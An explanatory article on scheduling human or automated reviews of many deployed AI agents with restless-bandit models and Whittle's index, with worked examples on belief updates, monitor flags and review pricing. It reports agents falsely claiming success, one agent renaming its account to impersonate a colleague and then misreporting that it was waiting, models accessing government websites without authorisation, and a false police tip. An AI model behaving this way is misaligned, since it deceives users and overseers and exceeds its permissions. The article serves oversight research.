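# Scheduling reviews of many deployed AI agents with restless bandits and Whittle's index

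## Why reviewing many agents at once is a restless bandit problem

A restless bandit problem involves dividing limited effort among several processes that keep changing whether or not they receive any. The mathematician Peter Whittle introduced it in the late 1980s, along with the Whittle index, a practical rule for choosing among the processes. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine, and researchers still call each process an arm or a project.

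An organisation that runs many AI agents faces a problem of this kind. An agent here is a deployed AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and the fleet is all the agents running at the same time. In a review, a person or an automated reviewer examines one agent's recent work. Reviewers can examine only a few agents a day, so someone has to choose each day which ones to review. The other agents keep working, and any of them may develop a fault, a condition that causes loss in every period until a reviewer finds and corrects it.

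### Many agents, few reviewers

Only a minority of users run several agents at once, but the practice is no longer rare. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing coding and other work to agents. It found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI ran five or more at once, while 67.4% of users on other organisations' accounts never ran two together. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the tool and know it well, so their figure is an early sign rather than a typical one. Staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, too much for anyone to watch as it happened.

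*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

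People already ration that attention, more by habit than by calculation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers found agent-written code hard to review and settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the general problem as one of allocating attention, since a supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds, and must ask which of them deserve scrutiny.

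Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how long an agent's action can go unseen or unreported. In June, models that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, including a Medicare statistics service, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the access happened on 18 June, OpenAI discovered it in mid-August while looking back over earlier activity, and the company emailed the government on 10 September. Better-chosen reviews could have shortened only the eight weeks or so before OpenAI noticed the access, since the rest of the delay was slow reporting.

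In the other incident, on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Both incidents happened in the developers' own training or testing, so they are poor evidence of how often customers' agents go wrong, but better evidence about delay.

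### The classic bandit and the Gittins index

A single agent can be modeled as a Markov decision process, which describes something that changes step by step and that a decision maker can partly steer. The process consists of states, actions, a reward or loss for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A simple model might have two states, sound and faulty, and two actions, review and leave alone. Each day, a sound agent has a small chance of becoming faulty, and a faulty agent causes a fixed loss. A review makes a faulty agent sound again. A policy assigns an action to every state. When nobody can see directly whether the agent is faulty, the state is replaced by a belief, which is the probability that the agent is now faulty given everything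 observed so far.

In the classic multi-armed bandit problem, a decision maker has several such processes, called projects, and can work on only one in each period. The chosen project yields a reward and moves to a new state, while the others stay as they were. Later rewards count for less, so a reward $t$ periods away is multiplied by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. John Gittins and D. M. Jones solved this problem, which researchers had long thought intractable, as Niño-Mora (2023) recounts in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*. They showed that, although the best choice seems to depend on the states of all the projects together, one can calculate a number for each project from its own rewards and transition probabilities, and always working on the project with the highest number is optimal.

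That number is the Gittins index. For a project in state $i$ it is the best rate of reward obtainable by working on the project for a while and then stopping:

$$G(i)=\max_{\tau\geq 1}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t\, r(X_t)\,\middle|\,X_0=i\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t\,\middle|\,X_0=i\right]}$$

Here $X_t$ is the state after $t$ periods of work, $r$ is the reward, and $\tau$ is the time when work stops, which may depend on what has happened so far. The numerator is discounted reward and the denominator is discounted time.

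An example with two projects shows how the index works. Project A yields a reward of 5 every time someone works on it. Project B yields 2 the first time, 10 the second time and nothing after that. With $\beta = 0.9$, the index of A is 5. For B, stopping after one period gives a rate of 2, and stopping after two gives $(2+0.9\times 10)/(1+0.9)$, or about 5.8. B's index is the higher rate, 5.8, so B comes first. Working on B twice and then on A forever gives a total of 51.5. Choosing the project with the highest immediate reward would mean always working on A, for a total of 50. Working on A for one period before following the B-then-A schedule gives 51.35.

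The reason the index works is easiest to see by swapping two blocks of work. Suppose one block lasts $T_1$ periods and is worth $R_1$, discounted to its own start, and another lasts $T_2$ periods and is worth $R_2$. Doing them in that order yields $R_1+\beta^{T_1}R_2$, and the reverse order yields $R_2+\beta^{T_2}R_1$. A line of algebra shows that the original order is better exactly when

$$\frac{R_1}{1-\beta^{T_1}}>\frac{R_2}{1-\beta^{T_2}}$$

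Since $1-\beta^{T}$ is proportional to the discounted length of a block, this compares reward per unit of discounted time, as the index does. Projects with random rewards need a longer proof, and Niño-Mora lists several. Even without random rewards, the swap requires the second block to be worth $R_2$ whether it starts now or $T_1$ periods from now, which holds if projects stay frozen while they wait.

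### What changes when waiting projects keep moving

The index rule fails if the example changes in one way. Project A still pays 5 each time, but it becomes permanently worthless if it is left alone for a single period. Its Gittins index is still 5, because the formula includes only what happens to a project while someone works on it. The rule therefore still starts with B and collects 11 over two periods, but by then A is worthless. Staying with A throughout would have earned 50. The rule was optimal in the original example, but now it earns less than a quarter of the best possible total.

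Agents are much more like the second version of A than the first. Suppose reviewers have just found two agents to be sound, but one has a 20% chance of developing a fault on any day and the other a 1% chance. After ten days without review, the first has about an 89% chance of being faulty and the second just under 10%. The value of a review is the difference between what happens if the agent is reviewed and what happens if it is left alone, so any sensible priority number for agents must account for both. Whittle's index does this, and it reduces to the Gittins index for projects that do stay frozen.

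### The problem stated exactly

Let there be $N$ agents and a review budget of $M$ reviews per period, with $M$ smaller than $N$. In period $t$, agent $n$ is in state $X_{n,t}$. The action $A_{n,t}$ is 1 if a reviewer examines the agent and 0 if not. An agent in state $i$ under action $a$ causes an expected loss $c_n^a(i)$ and moves to state $j$ with probability $p_n^a(i,j)$. Given the actions, each agent moves independently of the others. Let $L_t=\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n^{A_{n,t}}(X_{n,t})$ be the fleet's total loss in period $t$. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that minimises the long-run average loss

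$$\limsup_{H\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\frac{L_1+L_2+\dots+L_H}{H}\right]$$

subject to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A_{n,t}=M\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Niño-Mora gives this formulation with rewards instead of losses. The classic bandit is the special case in which $M$ is 1 and an agent left alone never changes state, except that it uses discounting instead of a long-run average. The long-run average suits a fleet that runs indefinitely, because a loss next month matters as much as a loss today. The formulation requires exactly $M$ reviews, but an organisation that wants the option of leaving reviewers idle can add $M$ fictitious agents that never cause any loss, and count a review of one of them as a review not made.

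This statement relies heavily on the assumptions that the organisation knows the transition probabilities and that each agent's faults are independent of the others'. The second assumption may well fail for agents built on the same underlying model, because a single flaw in the model could affect all of them together. If both assumptions hold, the agents interact only through the budget, since reviewing one agent leaves fewer reviews for the rest.

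### How hard the exact solution is

In principle, the whole fleet is a single large Markov decision process that dynamic programming, the standard method, can solve. The method sets up one equation for each joint state of the fleet, in which the state's value depends on the best choice of $M$ agents to review and on the values of all the states that might follow. In practice, there are too many equations. If each agent has 5 states, 20 agents have $5^{20}$ joint states, about 95 trillion, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take some 760 terabytes. With two reviews per period, there are also 190 pairs of agents to compare in each joint state. Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint states by five, so for 1,000 agents that number has 699 digits.

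If all 20 agents are identical, only the number of agents in each state matters. This reduces the 95 trillion joint states to 10,626, which a laptop can handle. But 1,000 identical agents with 5 states each still have about 42 billion possible combinations of these counts, and fleets that mix several kinds of agent have far more.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis gave strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid all this counting in general. They proved that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. It includes everything in NP, as well as problems such as deciding who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. "Hard" means that any problem in the class can be quickly translated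 into a restless bandit problem, so a fast exact method for restless bandits would give a fast method for all of them. In a remark that Niño-Mora quotes, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis called this "much more convincing evidence of intractability than NP-hardness". Their result holds even when every transition is deterministic, so sharing the budget is enough to make the problem hard, even without randomness.

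The theorem depends on PSPACE containing problems that no fast algorithm can solve, which complexity theorists almost universally believe. It also concerns the worst case over all restless bandit problems, including contrived ones, and a real fleet may have structure that makes scheduling much easier, as the identical agents do. The theorem also doesn't establish how close a fast algorithm can come to the best schedule for a particular kind of project. Niño-Mora describes work by Sudipto Guha and colleagues on several restricted classes of restless bandit. They found a fast algorithm that guarantees roughly half of the best possible reward for one of these classes, which includes a model of a radio user choosing among channels. A guarantee on reward does not translate directly into one on loss, and half is a weak guarantee for an organisation worried about faults. Still, the result shows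 that special cases can have useful rules even if the general problem is hard. Whittle required the budget to hold only on average, which lets one treat each agent separately.

No published work appears to use Whittle's index to schedule reviews of deployed AI agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) is the closest study of AI agents, but it covers agents that put questions to one shared person, whereas a faulty agent may give no sign that it needs attention. That paper cites a 2022 study by Abhinav Dahiya and colleagues that used the index to allocate human operators among semi-autonomous robots. Applying the index to a fleet of AI agents is therefore an extrapolation from evidence on robots, machines, patients and inspections.

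## Describing one agent by its states, its faults and what a review does

Because Whittle's approach treats each agent separately, building a schedule starts with a Markov decision process for one agent.

### What the state records

A feature of the agent belongs in the state if it changes over time and affects future losses or transitions. Whether the agent is sound or faulty always qualifies. The stage of the task qualifies if the risk changes as the work goes on, as it does for an agent that spends a week drafting a database migration and then runs it. Permissions qualify if the agent can gain or lose them while it works. If they never change, the modeller can leave them out of the state and give an agent with write access a higher loss than one with read-only access.

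*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multirobot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a state of this kind for delivery robots. The state pairs the number of the robot's current task with its condition, normal or fault. A robot with ten tasks has 20 such states, plus one for having finished. Its chance of failing can differ from task to task.

Each added feature multiplies the number of states. Five stages, three permission levels and two conditions make 30 states, which are still easy to compute with if all are visible. Hidden features make the computation much harder. If the hidden condition is either sound or faulty, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, but with three or more hidden conditions it becomes a list of probabilities. Liu (2021), in *Relaxed Indexability and Index Policy for Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, describes that extension as fundamentally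 more complex. *From Relaxed Indexability to Exact Indexability* (2026) reports that, with three or more conditions, the boundary between beliefs that justify a review and those that don't generally has no closed formula. It therefore makes sense to start with two hidden conditions and account for the seriousness of faults in the average loss.

### Visible and hidden faults

An agent that stops and reports an error has a visible fault. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 12% of stops by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another visible stop, in which the system halts the agent and calls a person after a classifier has blocked dangerous-looking actions three times in a row or 20 times in total.

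With other faults, the agent still appears to work well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where testers can check the database directly, false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which covers computer-aided design, counts a failure as silent if the agent produces a valid solid and reports that it has finished, but the solid fails at least one check. It puts invalid solids and cases where the agent doesn't claim to have finished in other categories, and ordinary software can detect both.

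Hidden faults can also persist in systems with many automated checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and has 4,286 unit tests. In the assistant's most dangerous class of failure, the language model turned an error into fluent, plausible content and delivered it to the user.

A reviewer may still be able to find what the agents missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. An agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs, but in 72% the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. These figures are approximate because a language model annotated the runs and nobody measured its agreement with human annotators.

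Some hidden faults look visible. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A dashboard would have shown that the agent had stalled, but not that it had never asked Alex or that it had altered an account. In practice, a fault is hidden if software can't reliably establish the agent's condition every period without using up a review.

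### Faults and recoveries between reviews

The simplest model uses only two probabilities to describe how an agent changes between reviews. In each period, a sound agent becomes faulty with probability $p$, and a faulty agent recovers by itself with probability $q$. Both depend on the length of the period. For an agent that works around the clock, a 2% chance of a new fault each day corresponds to about 0.08% each hour.

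If $p$ is constant, an agent that has stayed sound for a month is as likely to fail tomorrow as one that a reviewer corrected yesterday. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explored a similar assumption for single tasks, that the chance of failure is the same in every unit of work. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord measured task length by the time a human would need. Under this assumption, an agent that does twice as much work in a day has roughly twice the daily $p$, as long as $p$ is small.

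Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length can't establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, because most of the successes at long lengths come from the easy tasks. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps shared by both versions. A constant $p$ is therefore a reasonable starting point for an agent that does a stream of similar jobs, but letting $p$ vary with the stage is safer for one long project.

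A fault may disappear by itself if it exists only in the agent's working context and the next job starts with a new one, or if a broken outside service starts working again. Faults in stored memory or standing instructions tend to last. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no response to a problem fully removed the error. This is weak evidence that $q$ is zero, because a sample of failed runs excludes agents that recovered and went on to succeed.

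Warnings alone may not raise $q$ much. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on tool results that look successful but don't answer the request. When an automated judge flagged a run, the agent still reported the suspect figure 77.4% of the time. Setting $q$ to zero is the simple, pessimistic choice.

### What a review does

A review that only observes has no value by itself in this kind of model. If the transition probabilities and losses are the same with and without a review, every schedule gives the same expected loss. Observation reduces expected loss only if it leads to an action such as repairing the agent or deciding to stop using its output.

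A reviewer who finds a fault usually also tries to correct it, but restarting the agent from an earlier point may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They based these judgements on the records of the runs, and nobody reran the agents to check them.

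An organisation can also replace an agent without examining it. *Two families of indexable partially observable restless bandits and Whittle index computation* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2021) analyses this for machines. Service staff install a new machine, which may also be defective. The chance of a defect doesn't depend on the old machine's condition, so inspecting the old machine wouldn't improve the schedule. The equivalent for agents is redeployment from a clean configuration, which suits cheap, interchangeable agents that keep little memory between jobs.

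If a reviewer can withdraw an agent for good, the model needs another state, "withdrawn", whose loss is the value of the work the agent no longer does. Without that loss, the best policy in the model would be to withdraw every agent, since a withdrawn agent never causes a fault. If a fresh agent replaces the withdrawn one immediately, withdrawal is the same as a restart.

### The loss from a fault

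$c$ is the average loss from leaving a faulty agent at work for one period. It can be measured in money, hours of rework or any other unit, as long as the unit is the same for the whole fleet. Doubling every agent's $c$ doesn't change which agent to review first.

Irreversible harm fits this description badly, because an agent can do it within minutes of going wrong. Such harm seems to be rare per action. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example), though Claude classified the actions one at a time, often without seeing what happened afterwards. According to Anthropic's account of auto mode, the company's log of internal incidents includes deleted remote code branches and an engineer's access token uploaded to a computing cluster.

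One can still include such harm in $c$ as an expected value. If a faulty agent causes $200 of routine damage a day and also has a 1% chance each day of causing $50,000 of damage, then $c$ is $700. This is right if the accident can happen repeatedly. If it can happen only once, an agent that has been faulty for a long time has probably already done the damage, so a review would come too late to prevent it.

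In an illustrative model from the paper by Wang and colleagues, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, the chance that a run is contaminated but can still be saved peaks at 28% around step 25 and falls to 6% by step 100. A fixed loss per period would instead make the neglected run look more and more urgent. Adding a 25% chance of recovery at each contaminated step raises the chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

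Averaging also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1,000, which few organisations would accept. For harm on that scale, blocking the action beforehand with restricted permissions or a classifier is better than relying on a review schedule.

### The hidden-fault model

*A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, 2026) studies which patients health workers should contact when they can't see who has stopped following treatment. The model applies directly to AI agents, with a faulty agent in place of a patient who has lapsed and a review in place of a contact.

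At the start of a day, the agent is faulty with probability $x$. If a reviewer examines it, the reviewer finds and corrects any fault before it causes that day's loss, so the expected loss is zero. If nobody examines it, the expected loss is $cx$. By the next morning, the belief has become

$$x'=\begin{cases}p & \text{after a review}\\[2pt] p+(1-p-q)\,x & \text{without one.}\end{cases}$$

The second line adds the probabilities of the two ways the agent can be faulty tomorrow. Either it is sound today and develops a fault, with probability $(1-x)p$, or it is faulty today and doesn't recover, with probability $x(1-q)$. After a review the belief is $p$, not zero, because the agent has had one period to develop a new fault. Niño-Mora and Pellitero García use a reward for each patient who follows treatment, while this version uses a loss for each faulty agent, but the two are equivalent.

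They also assume that $q$ is positive and that $p+q$ is less than 1, so a review does more good than waiting for the agent to recover. With $q=0$, a limiting case of their model, the belief $k$ periods after a review is

$$x_k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Days since the last review | Belief if $p=0.02$ | Belief if $p=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 65.1% |

Without a review in those ten days, the first agent is faulty for about 1.0 days on average and the second for about 4.1. The second agent's daily fault probability is five times as high, but its expected loss is only four times as high, because an agent that is already faulty can't become faulty again. Self-recovery further slows the rise in the belief and caps it at $p/(p+q)$. With $p=0.10$ and $q=0.05$, the belief is 54% after ten days and never exceeds 67%.

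When $p$ and $q$ are known, the belief depends only on the number of days since the last review, because the agent is sound after every review, whatever the reviewer found. The scheduler therefore needs to store only that number for each agent.

### Stuck agents and repairs that fail

Dahiya and colleagues study robots whose faults are visible. A robot that gets stuck, in a pothole for instance, stays stuck until a human operator takes over, and the operator may need several attempts to free it. An operator can also take over a working robot to improve its chances with a difficult task. Nobody has to infer a robot's condition, so the model has no belief states, and the main loss is delay.

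This structure suits agents whose faults stop their work, such as a coding agent that lacks a credential or a data-processing agent that halts on a malformed file. It would be a poor choice for an agent that answers customers or writes reports, because its faulty work can look finished. For an agent that can fail in both ways, the state can be either "stopped", when the agent needs help, or "working, with belief $x$", when it needs checking.

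In other cases, a review reveals a fault but may not repair it. Mate, Killian and colleagues model this situation for health workers visiting patients in *Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions* (2020). A visit reveals the patient's true condition, so the uncertainty "collapses". The condition then changes at random, with a better chance of improvement than if nobody had visited. The visit comes too late to affect that day's result, whereas a review in the hidden-fault model prevents that day's loss.

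When repairs can fail, the result of the last review matters. Suppose an agent has a daily fault probability of 2% and never recovers by itself, and that repairs work 60% of the time. If the reviewer found the agent sound, the belief that it is faulty the next day is 2%. If the reviewer found a fault, that belief is $0.4+0.6\times0.02$, or about 41%. Five days after the review, the two beliefs are 9.6% and 46%. Mate and colleagues represent this as two chains of beliefs, one for each possible finding. The agent moves one place along its chain each day without a review, and a new review sends it to the start of one of the chains, depending on the finding.

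Collapsing bandits suit agents whose faults are easy to recognise but hard to remove. For example, an agent may keep misreading an ambiguous policy, and a reviewer who rewrites its instructions can't tell at once whether the change has worked. The hidden-fault model suits routine work in which a competent reviewer can immediately fix faults such as a wrong setting or a bad entry in the agent's memory. Both models assume that the reviewer recognises every fault, and relaxing that assumption requires adding a probability that the reviewer misses one.

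### Updating the belief from an automated monitor

Many organisations also run automated monitors on all their agents, including those that nobody reviews that day. A monitor's signal changes the belief by Bayes' rule. Let $s$ be the probability that the monitor flags a faulty agent and $f$ the probability that it flags a sound one. After a flag, the belief goes from $x$ to

$$\frac{s\,x}{s\,x+f\,(1-x)}.$$

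When the monitor stays quiet, the same formula applies with $1-s$ and $1-f$ in place of $s$ and $f$.

The judge in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. Suppose a monitor with these rates checks each agent once a day, before the reviewers choose which agents to review. Take 1,000 agents with $p=0.02$, each ten days after its last review. About 183 are faulty, and the monitor flags 151 of them. It also flags 114 of the 817 sound agents. A flagged agent is therefore faulty with probability 151/265, or 57%. Of the 735 unflagged agents, 32 (4.4%) are faulty. If the reviewers don't review a flagged agent, the usual daily step raises the belief that it is faulty from 57% to 58%.

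A quiet monitor therefore has nearly the same effect as a recent review, since it leaves the belief at 4.4%, the level it would reach a little over two days after a review. The belief after a flag depends on the agent's history. One day after a review, when the belief is 2%, the same flag raises it to just 11%.

A monitor that misreads an unusual but harmless task today will probably misread it again tomorrow, so a second flag should raise the belief from 58% to less than the 89% it would reach if the monitor's mistakes were independent from day to day. Error rates must also refer to the same period that the model uses. The full classifier in Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, but a sound agent that takes 200 actions a day would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block each day, if the errors were independent.

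Adding a monitor also makes the schedule harder to analyse, because the belief then depends on the sequence of flags and quiet days as well as the days since the last review. *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (Niño-Mora, 2026) also uses Bayes' rule to account for an uncertain signal before applying the change of state, but its signals come only from the projects that the decision maker selects. Niño-Mora and Pellitero García leave partial observation of unselected patients to future work, so their index formula doesn't cover a fleet whose monitor watches every agent.

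## Pricing reviews with Whittle's relaxation

If reviews were unlimited, an organisation could schedule each agent's reviews separately. In 1988, Whittle found a way to do nearly the same under a budget. He replaced the budget with a price for each review, solved the easier problem that results, and converted the solution into a schedule that obeys the budget.

### A budget that holds only on average

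The original problem requires exactly $M$ reviews in every period. Whittle required only that the long-run average be $M$. If $B_t$ is the number of reviews in period $t$, the new rule is

$$\lim_{H\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\frac{B_1+B_2+\dots+B_H}{H}\right]=M.$$

An organisation with 100 reviews a day could then do 130 on Monday and 70 on Tuesday.

This change can't raise the lowest attainable average loss. A schedule with exactly $M$ reviews in every period also averages $M$, so every schedule that obeyed the old rule obeys the new one. The new rule also allows other schedules, some of which may have a lower loss. The lowest average loss under the new rule is the relaxation bound, and no schedule with exactly $M$ reviews in every period can go below it.

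*Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) notes that the best schedule under the new rule is usually impossible to carry out. That schedule's loss is still a lower bound on the loss of any real schedule. If a real schedule loses $1,200 a day and the bound is $1,141, switching to another schedule can save at most $59 a day.

### A charge for each review

The average budget still ties the agents together. Whittle removed this tie with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device that replaces a constraint with a price. Suppose the organisation can make as many reviews as it likes but pays $\lambda$ for each one. It also receives a fixed credit of $\lambda M$ per period, enough to pay for the reviews in the budget. Writing $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ for the long-run average under policy $\pi$, the lowest total it can achieve is

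$$D(\lambda)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(c_n^{A_n}(X_n)+\lambda A_n\right)\right]-\lambda M.$$

Each term in the sum now involves only one agent, and no constraint links the agents. Knowing the state of one agent doesn't help with another either, because they change independently. The problem therefore splits into $N$ separate ones:

$$D(\lambda)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}D_n(\lambda)-\lambda M,\qquad D_n(\lambda)=\min_{\pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi_n}\left[c_n^{A_n}(X_n)+\lambda A_n\right].$$

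$D_n(\lambda)$ is the lowest average cost of running agent $n$ alone when each review costs $\lambda$. Treating 20 agents with five states each separately means solving 20 five-state problems instead of one problem with 95 trillion states. The problem also splits by agent when the states are beliefs, as in the treatment model of Niño-Mora and Pellitero García and in *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026).

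$D(\lambda)$ is a lower bound on the loss of any real schedule at any price $\lambda$. A real schedule makes exactly $M$ reviews per period, so its charges of $\lambda M$ cancel the $\lambda M$ refund, leaving its true loss. $D(\lambda)$ is the minimum over all policies, including real schedules, so it can't exceed that loss. A badly chosen price gives a valid but weak bound. For example, if reviews are free, the best policy in the hidden-fault model is to review every agent every day, which only shows that the loss is at least zero.

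Whittle himself described $\lambda$ as a subsidy for leaving a project alone. The multiplier can equally be a charge for service, as Glazebrook, in *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems*, points out. The two readings agree because

$$\lambda A_n=\lambda-\lambda(1-A_n).$$

Charging for each review is the same as charging for every agent in every period and refunding the charge, as the subsidy, whenever an agent isn't reviewed. The flat charge is the same under every schedule, so it can't affect which schedule is best.

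### Finding the right price

In this example, a fleet of 100 identical agents has a budget of 30 reviews a day. Each sound agent has a 10% chance of developing a hidden fault each day, a faulty agent costs $100 a day, and faults never disappear by themselves. As in the hidden-fault model, a review corrects any fault before it causes that day's loss.

For one such agent, the only choice is how many days to leave between reviews. With a review every third day, the expected losses over a cycle are $10, $19 and zero, an average of $9.67 a day. With a review every fourth day, the average is $14.03. If each review costs $60, reviews add $20 a day to the first schedule and $15 to the second, for totals of $29.67 and $29.03. Reviewing every fifth day costs $30.10 a day in total, so the four-day interval is best. The whole fleet then uses 25 reviews a day, less than the budget, so a price of $60 is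 too high.

The shape of $D$ shows that adjusting the price in this way leads to the best bound. At price $\lambda$, a policy's total is its average loss plus $\lambda$ times the amount by which its average number of reviews exceeds $M$. This total is a straight line in $\lambda$. $D(\lambda)$ is the height of the lowest line at each price, so $D$ is concave and any local maximum is also its highest point. Its slope is the number of reviews demanded at that price minus $M$, so raising the price improves the bound when demand exceeds $M$, and lowering the price improves it when demand is below $M$. In papers that maximise reward, the bound is instead an upper bound that is convex in $\lambda$, and the best bound is its minimum.

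Niño-Mora and Pellitero García find the price by bisection, repeatedly trying the middle of the range and discarding the half that can't contain the answer. Each step solves one small problem per agent, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the fleet. In the example, the price must lie between zero and $1,000 because a new fault takes ten days on average to appear after a review, so no review can save more than ten days of loss.

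| Price tried | Best interval between reviews | Reviews demanded per day | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500.00 | 16 days | 6.3 | lower |
| $250.00 | 9 days | 11.1 | lower |
| $125.00 | 6 days | 16.7 | lower |
| $62.50 | 4 days | 25.0 | lower |
| $31.25 | 3 days | 33.3 | raise |
| $46.88 | 3 days | 33.3 | raise |
| $54.69 | 4 days | 25.0 | lower |

The search converges to $52.30, the price at which three-day and four-day intervals are equally good. Demand drops from 33.3 to 25 reviews a day at that price, so no price alone produces a demand of exactly 30. But because the two intervals are equally good, the organisation can mix them. Reviewing 60 agents every third day and 40 every fourth uses 20 + 10 = 30 reviews a day. The fleet's average loss is then $1,141 a day, which is the relaxation bound.

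### The same problem as a linear programme

A linear programme minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and standard software can solve very large ones. It finds the bound and the price in a single calculation. Let $z_n^a(i)$ be the long-run fraction of periods in which agent $n$ is in state $i$ and receives action $a$. The relaxed problem is to choose these fractions to minimise

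$$\sum_{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{a} c_n^a(i)\,z_n^a(i)$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
z_n^a(i)&\geq 0 &&\text{for every } n, i, a,\\
\sum_{i}\sum_{a}z_n^a(i)&=1 &&\text{for every } n,\\
\sum_{a}z_n^a(j)&=\sum_{i}\sum_{a}z_n^a(i)\,p_n^a(i,j) &&\text{for every } n, j,\\
\sum_{n}\sum_{i}z_n^1(i)&=M.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines make the numbers proper fractions of time, since an agent is always in exactly one state and receives exactly one action. The third is a flow balance, which requires that in the long run an agent enters each state as often as it occupies it. This prevents the programme from placing an agent permanently in a harmless state that it would leave. The last line is the average budget, the only line that involves more than one agent. When the agents are identical, a programme for a single agent is enough, with a review in a fraction $M/N$ of periods. Weber (2013) sets it out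 in that form in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*.

In the example, an agent's state is the number of days since its last review. On a typical day of the optimal solution, 30 agents are at one day, 30 at two days, 30 at three days and 10 at four days. Reviewers examine 20 of the agents at three days and all 10 at four days. The 70 agents they leave alone cause expected losses of $300 at one day, $570 at two days and $271 at three days, which again total $1,141.

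For 1,000 different agents with five states each, the programme has only 10,000 variables and 6,001 equations. Beliefs can take infinitely many values, so a modeller has to limit the number of states, for instance by treating any agent not reviewed for more than 60 days as being in the same state.

Software that solves the programme also returns a multiplier for the budget constraint, which is the price. Niño-Mora (1999), in *Restless bandits, partial conservation laws and indexability*, uses linear programming duality to show that the bound at the best price equals the programme's optimum, so one can search for that price instead of solving the programme. Tighter bounds exist, but they take more computation. Niño-Mora recounts in his review that he and Bertsimas constructed a series of $N$ linear programmes, starting with Whittle's relaxation and ending with the exact problem, which is exponentially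 large.

### The index rule

For an agent in a given state, there is normally one price at which reviewing it and leaving it alone are equally good. This is the Whittle index of that state. A review is worthwhile when its price is below the index and not when it is above. Some models have states with no such single price, so one has to check that the index exists before using it.

In the example, the index is $52.30 for an agent three days past its last review and $81.46 for an agent four days past. Shortening the review interval from four days to three reduces the average loss by $4.36 a day and adds one-twelfth of a review per day, so each extra review avoids a loss of $52.30, which is the index at three days. *A fast-pivoting algorithm for Whittle's restless bandit index* (2026) accordingly describes the index as the marginal productivity of the resource in a given state.

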